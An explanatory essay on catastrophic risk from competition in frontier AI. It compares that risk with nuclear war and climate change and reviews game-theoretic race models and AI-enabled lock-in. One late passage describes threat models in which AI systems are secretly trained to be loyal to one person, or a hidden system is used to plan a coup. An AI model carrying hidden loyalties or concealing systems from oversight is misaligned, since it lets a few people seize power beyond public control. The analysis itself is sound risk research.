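# Catastrophic risk from competition in frontier AI, and how it ranks beside nuclear war and climate change

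## What frontier AI competition is and what it means to rank a risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, almost all in the United States or China, do most of that work. Many researchers, and several heads of the companies themselves, have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war or worse. Some also argue that competition adds to the danger, because a developer that fears being overtaken by a rival has less time for safety work and less reason to wait. Disputes over these claims often extend beyond AI, since some people would deal with nuclear war or climate change first and others doubt that anyone can compare such dangers at all. People also disagree partly because they use words like "race", "catastrophe" and "risk" loosely.

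### Who competes, and for what

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they compete with one another at least as closely as with anyone abroad. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capabilities index. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record on that index for sixteen days in spring 2025 before OpenAI retook it with o3. The Chinese field is broader, with technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them let anyone download their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China.

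The commercial prize in frontier AI is clear, and so far American companies have won it. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The political prize is larger but much less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. It also quotes Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These statements reflect the idea that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves and improve so quickly that the first state to reach that point gains an advantage no rival can undo. The political scientist James Fearon argues, however, that countermeasures could protect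 nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and others expect spies to erase any lead. But belief in such an advantage is enough to drive governments and companies to compete, even if the advantage isn't real.

An AI race, strictly defined, is a competition with a prize for finishing first, so each developer or state gains by moving faster than its rivals. The American companies seem to fit that description, but China may not. Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed nearly all of the story that it is. They also note that Washington has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in an all-out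 race would be unlikely to do. They worry that China may start racing if enough Americans insist that it already is.

### How close the leaders are

The usual estimate in late 2026 is that the best Chinese models are six or seven months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scores 47. Ahmed (2026) reports those scores in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and thinks the lag could widen to nine months.

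Estimates of the US lead over China fluctuate. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one public ranking, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June.

Some sources report a much smaller gap, expressed as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives around 3%. These percentages can be consistent with a lag measured in months. Epoch's figures for late 2025 give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3. The difference is under 6%, but the record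 score on that index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the difference equals more than seven months of progress.

A lead is probably better measured in months, which show roughly how long the leader could stand still before the follower caught up. This assumes the follower keeps its speed. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at 13 to 14 months if they could not. The United States also has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, nonetheless concluded from a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how many months would be enough and getting no clear answer.

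### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasters often set the threshold at more than 10% of people within five years, which today means more than 800 million deaths. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population, so it falls below this threshold. A nuclear war followed by worldwide famine could exceed it. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben reports in *A human environmentalism* that Bill Gates's best guess for an AI disaster is a billion deaths, which would also exceed it. Gates thinks it would be "pretty hard" for AI to kill everyone.

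An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A pathogen that left no survivors would be one. A war that killed a third of humanity would not necessarily be one, because the survivors could in principle rebuild. People differ greatly over how much this distinction matters. Someone who counts deaths would see the step from 90% dead to 100% dead as a tenth of the harm, while someone who cares mainly about the very long future would see it as the most important step.

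Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to reverse for a very long time. The standard example is a dictatorship that uses AI to watch and coerce its subjects, and so no longer depends on police or soldiers who might refuse an order. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays made an influential case for an American lead in AI, feared that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues reject most of his case but call this fear reasonable. A lock-in can occur without anyone dying. A dictatorship that covered the whole world and had no prospect of ending would also be an existential catastrophe, but one limited to a single country would not.

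### Hazard and cumulative risk

A "10% risk" means very little without a time period. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). To compare that with a yearly chance of nuclear war, one needs the hazard, which is the rate per month or year at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred.

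Cut the period into many short slices. If the hazard during a slice is h and the slice lasts Δt, the chance of getting through it is about 1 − hΔt, and the chance of getting through the whole period is the product of all these terms. As the slices shrink, the product approaches exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up over time. What remains is the cumulative risk, the probability of at least one catastrophe:

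P = 1 − exp(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and P = 0.113, or about 11%. A hazard of 0.5% a year for a century gives H = 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 and P of about 39%. These hypothetical cases show that a low hazard can produce a higher total probability than a much higher one if it lasts long enough. Simply adding the hazards would have given 12% and 50%. The error grows with H because addition keeps counting risk after the catastrophe has already happened. The formula can also convert a probability back into a hazard, so 10% in a decade corresponds to a steady hazard of a little over 1% a year.

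The risk depends only on the total H, so a hazard of 2% a month for six months gives the same 11% risk as 1% a month for twelve. An AI slowdown that doubles the length of the dangerous period therefore reduces the risk only if it cuts the monthly hazard by more than half.

The long-run risk also depends heavily on whether the hazard stays constant. Rendall and colleagues call it a "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. That is right if the hazard stays at 0.5% a year, since the cumulative risk then passes 99% within a thousand years. But if the hazard starts at 0.5% and falls by 2% of its value each year, the cumulative hazard H never exceeds 0.25, and the cumulative risk levels off at about 22%. Failure is therefore nearly certain only if the hazard does not fall towards zero in this way.

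Nobody knows the true hazard rate for AI or for nuclear war, and putting an average rate into the formula overstates the cumulative risk. Suppose the evidence makes annual rates of zero and 1% equally likely. The average is 0.5%, which the formula converts to a 39% risk over a century. The correct figure is about 32%, half of the 63% risk that a 1% rate would produce. The overstatement grows as the rate becomes more uncertain.

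### The Statement on AI Risk

The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk did much to establish the habit of naming AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published it on 30 May 2023. Its signatories want the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a long letter to draw broader agreement. The statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to "open up discussion", according to its short preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

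Hundreds of people signed the AI extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities and people who study pandemics, nuclear technology and climate change also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Critics pointed out that some of the signatories were investing heavily in the technology they warned about, and suspected that the statement was a public relations effort.

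The sentence commits its signatories to fairly little. It gives no probability or date, and it does not mention competition between developers or climate change. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three, although the press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", makes a stronger claim than the text people signed.

That last omission does not imply a ranking. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had ranked AI above climate change in an interview three weeks earlier, though he added that he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change". But McKibben also signed, and he still calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced. People who rank the two dangers in opposite order could sign the same sentence, which probably helps explain why so many people did.

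### Three questions to keep apart

Ranking a risk that competition contributes to involves three separate questions: how large the danger is, how much of it competition causes, and how much further effort would reduce it. People arguing about AI often confuse them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%, and that without competition it would be 8%. Competition then accounts for 2 percentage points of the risk. Suppose also that a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer, would remove half of that share, or 1 percentage point, and that the same money and diplomacy would cut the chance of an equally bad nuclear war from 4% to 2%. Someone who accepted these figures should consider AI the larger danger but work on nuclear weapons first, because that work would reduce the risk of catastrophe by twice as much.

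Competition's share is perhaps the hardest of these quantities to estimate, since doing so requires comparing the actual world with one that nobody can observe. The share could even be negative. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the critical moment and get safety right. If he is right, competing hard to build that lead might reduce the danger.

Comparisons with climate change show the same confusion. In The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), the journalist Chico Harlan writes about how the two compete for public attention. The philosopher Toby Ord tells Harlan that AI is the larger threat to humanity's survival. Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, objects that climate change is already killing people. Both can be right, because Ord is talking about the chance of extinction and Stokes about present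 harm. Harlan adds that proven ways to cut emissions are available, while no comparable remedy exists for a loss of control over AI. This difference affects what further effort on each would achieve.

Rendall and colleagues hold that racing endangers everyone, including the winner, because it invites war and a loss of human control over AI. Others worry less about one sudden disaster than about lock-in or gradual failure. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes the latter to Harlan as people automating one process after another until something in the whole system goes wrong. Opponents of a slowdown reply that an authoritarian rival would use the time to take the lead. Stokes and McKibben would put climate change first, and other writers would put nuclear war first, arguing that these dangers are better understood and already present. Others treat AI chiefly as a cross-cutting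 risk, which changes the likelihood or severity of other dangers and also causes harm directly. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, regards forecasts of AI-driven extinction as "prophecies" because they all rely on critical assumptions that nobody can test.

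## Why competition could make a catastrophe more likely

Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions also applies to the claim that racing makes a catastrophe more likely, since nobody can rerun history without the race. But economists and philosophers have written their assumptions down as formal models, so a critic can change one and see which conclusions no longer hold. The models are mostly useful for working out why sensible people who all want to avoid a catastrophe might still make one more likely, but they can't be used to calculate its probability.

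Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could otherwise spend on getting ahead. If there is a reward for being first, a careful developer may lose to a careless one, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may then determine the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race also shortens the time developers spend at each level of capability, so they reach the next level with less safety research behind them.

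### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a simple game. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

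Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. So the runner-up stays behind as long as

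s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, and therefore chooses

s = min(1, D/e)

If the leader is ahead by D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, it chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If e = 1, it chooses s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. The runner-up loses in all of these cases, but when e is above 0.2, its presence is enough to make the leader take fewer precautions.

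Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead leaves room for caution holds in this game, because safety rises with the lead, D. But the game takes the lead as given and leaves out any risks a country ran to build it. Halving enmity, e, also raises safety exactly as much as doubling D, until the leader reaches total safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that capability mostly decides the race, while a low μ means that a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, run a 50% risk of disaster. If they know both capabilities, the risk is 67%. For five teams, the risks are 80% and 83%. Extra teams raise the risk because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. Knowing the capabilities also raises it, because teams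 that see they are almost level cut their safety almost to nothing.

Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the extra competition makes a weak team unlikely to win. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but no regulator could realistically arrange that.

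If enmity drives the danger, sharing the prize should reduce it. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a promise by every firm to give away a fixed share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose e = 1 and the firms pledge half of those profits to causes they value as much as their own earnings. Losing is then half as bad, so the effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk in the example above drops from 80% to 60%. The risk would fall less if the firms valued the causes less. Bova and colleagues find that firms have most to gain from such a promise when the race is most dangerous, but they acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to break its word.

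### Why nobody slows down alone

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described competition in AI development in 2019 as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Imagine two firms that earn 3 each if both take care and 2 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and its rival earns 1. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 1 more by rushing, so both rush and earn 2 instead of 3. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or misjudges the danger. According to Bova and colleagues, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield found legal and economic incentives of this kind in AI, compared them with those in several other industries, and doubted that existing competition law could correct them on its own.

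Firms may not calculate like this at all. The Anh Han and co-authors have studied evolutionary models of races in which firms simply learn from one another, copying strategies they see succeed. Without policy incentives, firms in these models often ignore safety norms in the hope of beating their rivals. But the group's 2020 paper *To Regulate or Not* finds that regulation helps only in some cases. If someone can win the race soon, firms that ignore safety tend to win and leave society worse off, and regulation can help if the danger is large enough. In a long race, society sometimes gains from more risk-taking, and strict safety rules would then do harm. A government would therefore need some idea of both the danger and the length of the race before regulating.

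### How much speed the race might add

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster developers go when they compete and how much risk this adds. The paper models three AI companies during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. At full speed, each puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the takeoff takes 18 months.

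Slower research delays the end of the takeoff by less than one might expect. Compute doubles every six months in the model, and because research has diminishing returns, research capacity doubles every twelve. A lab that puts a share x of its compute into capability research finishes after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

In the takeoff model, compute accumulates even during a complete pause, so a lab that slows down reaches each later level with more compute. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% therefore delays the finish only from 18 months to 22.1. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by the same author, uses the same model.

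Gan divides the danger into two parts. Models already in use create a state hazard, which adds up for as long as they keep running. Training a more capable model creates a step hazard, because its developers cannot be sure in advance how it will behave. Safety research reduces both. A year of safety research using 5% of compute cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use.

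Gan sets the cumulative risk of a catastrophe at full speed, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, at 75% as a scenario input, not an estimate. He took the figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that strict safety checks would cut the risk to about 40%. He used the 40% to set how quickly safety research works. The model's starting risk and much of the benefit of delay therefore rest on one group's judgement, and someone who rejects that judgement has no reason to accept the percentages that follow.

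The racing result comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by arriving a month earlier. Let V be the cumulative hazard added if all three labs sped up by a month. If only one does, it adds V/3, since its work accounts for a third of the industry's danger. In return, the lab gets its payoff a month sooner, worth 0.25%, and improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, worth another 2.5%. It keeps speeding up until V/3 = 2.75%, or V = 8.3%.

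Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so going faster doesn't improve any lab's chance of the prize and gains only the 0.25%. The other side of the comparison becomes the whole hazard V, including the part that one lab's speed imposes on the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The best common rule therefore slows everyone until V = 0.25%. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the rule would require.

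| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

These figures are for a scenario in which every lab uses 5% of its compute for safety. If every lab used 25%, the risk would be 53.6% with racing and 4.1% under the common rule.

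A research share of 0.06% is close to a ban, and capability still advances only because compute keeps growing. The rule also maximises the labs' combined payoff, leaving out both what the public would gain from better AI in the meantime and what it would lose in a catastrophe. The 69-month figure is therefore hardly a recommendation. The twelve-month limit on delay is probably closer to what a government might try, and it removes less than half of the risk.

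### What the labs are racing for

Gan also divides the added risk between the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. The split depends on which he removes first, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates behaves as if every private reward for speed were three times as large. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

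He chose the strength of the contest, rather than measuring it, so that the three labs would race with 50% of their compute in research. The 18 months are therefore an input as well. The value he needed is not absurd. It gives a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three were level. Still, the calculation shows only that if labs really do race this hard despite so much danger, impatience and the externality alone can't explain it.

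One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three labs. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to mild restraint by speeding up. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

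Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work, but the labs respond by racing harder. When every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from their customers. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the faster race would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

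Open publication does much better, at least in an ideal form where every lab publishes its capability findings at once and all of them work from a single shared frontier. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. The externality disappears too, because a lab that speeds up moves everyone's arrival date and danger in the same proportion. The labs then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they release. The model leaves out foreign rivals, which is a large omission when Chinese developers already learn so much from American models.

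### Whether a greater danger restrains the racers

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the prospect of a terrible catastrophe would not frighten everyone into stopping. In the paper's model, two players compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it.

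Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, each player would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and the prize is worth V. A player that deploys first can expect 0.5V − 5 − 1, while a player that stands by as its rival deploys can expect −5. The player faces the expected loss of 5 either way, so it deploys once V exceeds 2. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 12. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region" because players there rush to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 22. If each player would lose 100 instead of 10, the suicide region would stretch from 2 to 102.

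Although the size of a catastrophe cancels out, its probability still affects whether a player races. If the chance of a safe system fell from 50% to 10%, a player would hold back until V reached 10, because it would be less likely to collect the prize. So evidence that AGI is likely to fail could slow the race, even if showing how terrible failure would be could not.

A player's wish to prevent a catastrophe can make one more likely. Suppose a player believes that its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. It expects that going first will lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 if a catastrophe means a loss of 10. The smallest prize for which it will deploy then falls from 2 to 1. If the loss were 20, it would deploy for no prize at all. The more the player fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys, and its rival may well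 be reasoning in the same way. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to refrain. A developer that refrains from deploying AGI is still exposed to catastrophe if its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. Tan's remedies therefore change the payoffs. In the example, giving the loser about 45% of the prize would make both players wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. A fine for unsafe deployment would need to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. He concedes that nobody could pay that much, although a smaller fine would help. He also doubts that a limited AI disaster would stop the race, since the winner would still take everything.

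The result depends heavily on what a player expects its rival to do. In Tan's model, someone always deploys and the risk is the same whoever does, so restraint protects nobody. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with a model in which both sides can choose to develop AGI safely. According to Tan, they found that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way. But even in his account, a leader with reliable evidence that its rival is still far from AGI can put safety first. The danger returns near the end of the race, when a player that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

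Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that danger can restrain competitors, and they show how much danger is needed. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

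The outcome depends on the hazard the firms would face in a race. Fudenberg and Koh express this hazard as an equivalent constant rate and compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.5 and 1 when g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, two firms that are level cannot keep to a safe pace, because either can do better by racing, whatever the other does. If it is above 1, a permanent race is unstable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

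Between the cutoffs, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. Both firms would be better off if they slowed down together. But in one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. A firm that expected its rival to slow down too would choose restraint.

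Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly because restraint has different effects in their models. In Tan's model, a player that waits faces the same risk from someone else's system. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that pauses limits the danger until its rival catches up. Frontier AI is probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model when one developer is well ahead, and to Tan's when several are almost level. A country that expected to lose its independence to the winner, a form of lock-in, would also have less reason to wait than a firm that expected only lower profits.

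### Which conclusions survive a change of assumptions

One of the more robust results is that additional competitors increase the risk. In Gan's model, two racing labs put 11% of their compute into research and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, the research share is 50% and the risk is 75%, and with four, the share is 95% and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five labs.

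*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When an industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, much as they do in the suicide region. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Restricting chips could therefore either reduce or increase the risk.

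The effect of information about rivals depends partly on whether firms can respond to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing about rivals usually raises the risk, but their teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so a firm that cheats can expect its rival to start racing as soon as the rival finds out. They find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides new AI models for a time before releasing them can build a lead before anyone reacts. If the hazard is moderate, restraint can then be sustained only if the delay is short enough, but if the hazard is high enough, it can be sustained however long the delay.

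*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) relies on similar conditions in an earlier model where a firm can stop for good. Each firm must see at once when the other stops and trust the other to act rationally. With enough trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Openness therefore seems to help when developers can still change course, but it may do harm when each has only one decision left.

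The claim that the commercial contest causes most of the added risk depends much more on the assumed starting risk. When Gan lowers that risk from 75% to 25%, the gap in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, an average of 44%. Below a starting risk of about 11.8%, labs' impatience and the externality would be enough to push them past the 50% research share, so the contest isn't needed to explain why they race. In the surveys he cites, the median AI researcher's general estimate is 5 to 10%, though Gan expects the risk during a full-speed takeoff to be higher.

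The assumption that delay saves lives may be the hardest to defend. In *Racing to Ruin* the danger comes only from developing more advanced technology, so a firm that stops removes all future risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a paused system remains dangerous until safety research catches up with it. Gan includes both kinds of danger, and whether a slower takeoff is safer depends on how they compare. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra time, every month of delay would add a month of exposure. The racing labs would then have no reason to slow down, either on their own or under a common rule.

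The length of the takeoff matters for the same reason. With an 18-month takeoff and half of all compute used for research, one more month of delay removes 10.8% of cumulative hazard through better safety knowledge and adds 2.6% through longer exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, the knowledge removes about the same amount, 11.0%, but the exposure adds 6.4%, because the same total danger is spread over fewer months. A common rule still lowers the risk in that case from 77% to 9.8%, if the strength of the contest stays the same, but only by stretching the takeoff to 63 months. Gan assumes that half of the full-speed danger comes from having powerful models in use and half from training stronger ones. If nearly all of it came from models already in use, the case for a slower race would be much weaker, unless the extra months produced a lot of safety research.

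## How racing could lead to lock-in and accumulating damage

The models above treat a catastrophe as a single event and winning the race as a payoff. But winning could itself be dangerous if it gave the winner enough power to make its rule permanent. Even if nobody won, competition could push companies and governments to hand one decision after another to AI systems until people could no longer take them back. Rivals make it harder for a winner to entrench itself, but they also put anyone who keeps people in charge at a disadvantage.

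### Why AI could make power last

Regimes have often fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technologies spread new values, or soldiers and subjects rebelled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could protect a regime from all of these threats, and that whoever controlled it could build an institution that pursued almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but they don't assume superintelligence. They claim only that such an institution is feasible and say little about whether anyone would build it.

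Copies of an AI that had learned the founders' views in detail would keep their wishes intact. Written instructions leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, but the AI could answer such questions. Copies of it could run on every continent. If each copy had a 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three copies would go wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, so the copies must be far apart, because a meteor that hit one building would destroy every copy inside it.

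Keeping the goals stable is harder, because an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, so that its goals have no time to drift. The institution could also give several copies the same facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. If a line of argument kept changing the AI's values, the institution could forbid that argument. A ruler who feared drift enough could stop philosophy, or even all technological progress.

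The founders would first need to give the AI the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. This alignment problem should be easier for a dominant institution than for a company in a race, because the institution could ban every competing system and accept AI that was slow to run and expensive to check.

Enforcement might be cheap. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for space. In 2022, hardware that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, having one AI watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. A hundredfold drop in price would bring that below $900. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade.

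Lock-in could happen without anyone planning it at the start. AGI might speed up wars and changes of power so much that leaders who only wanted to live out their own lives would need to make society far more stable than it is now. Once they had done that, keeping it stable for a few more centuries might take little extra effort. A race that brings AGI sooner and leaves everyone afraid of their rivals would probably strengthen the motive to seek this stability.

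The philosopher William MacAskill gives a broader account of value lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). One of his examples is Confucianism, which competed with many other schools of thought in ancient China until the Han emperors gave it official support. It then shaped Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years. MacAskill argues that a society that wants to prevent a worse lock-in may have to make some of its own rules very hard to change, such as those that protect free debate.

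In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, describe how someone might seize such power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him and then supply them to the army. A few insiders could keep the most capable system to themselves and use it to plan a coup. If racing makes AI development more secretive, as Rendall and colleagues expect, hidden loyalties and hidden systems would be harder to discover.

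### What could still break a lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that the institution could store goals and suppress opponents, and less confident that it could keep an AI's values from drifting. They also worry that a cyberattack could do more damage in a highly centralised world than in today's. Over longer periods, the institution could meet a stronger alien civilisation or run out of usable energy.

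Natural disasters could threaten a regime that lasted a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of a natural existential catastrophe is about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that hazard stayed constant for a million years, H would equal 1 and the cumulative risk would be 63%. To last that long, a regime would therefore have to be much hardier than humanity is today. They think it would be, because computers don't need crops or sunlight and could run wherever there was another source of power.

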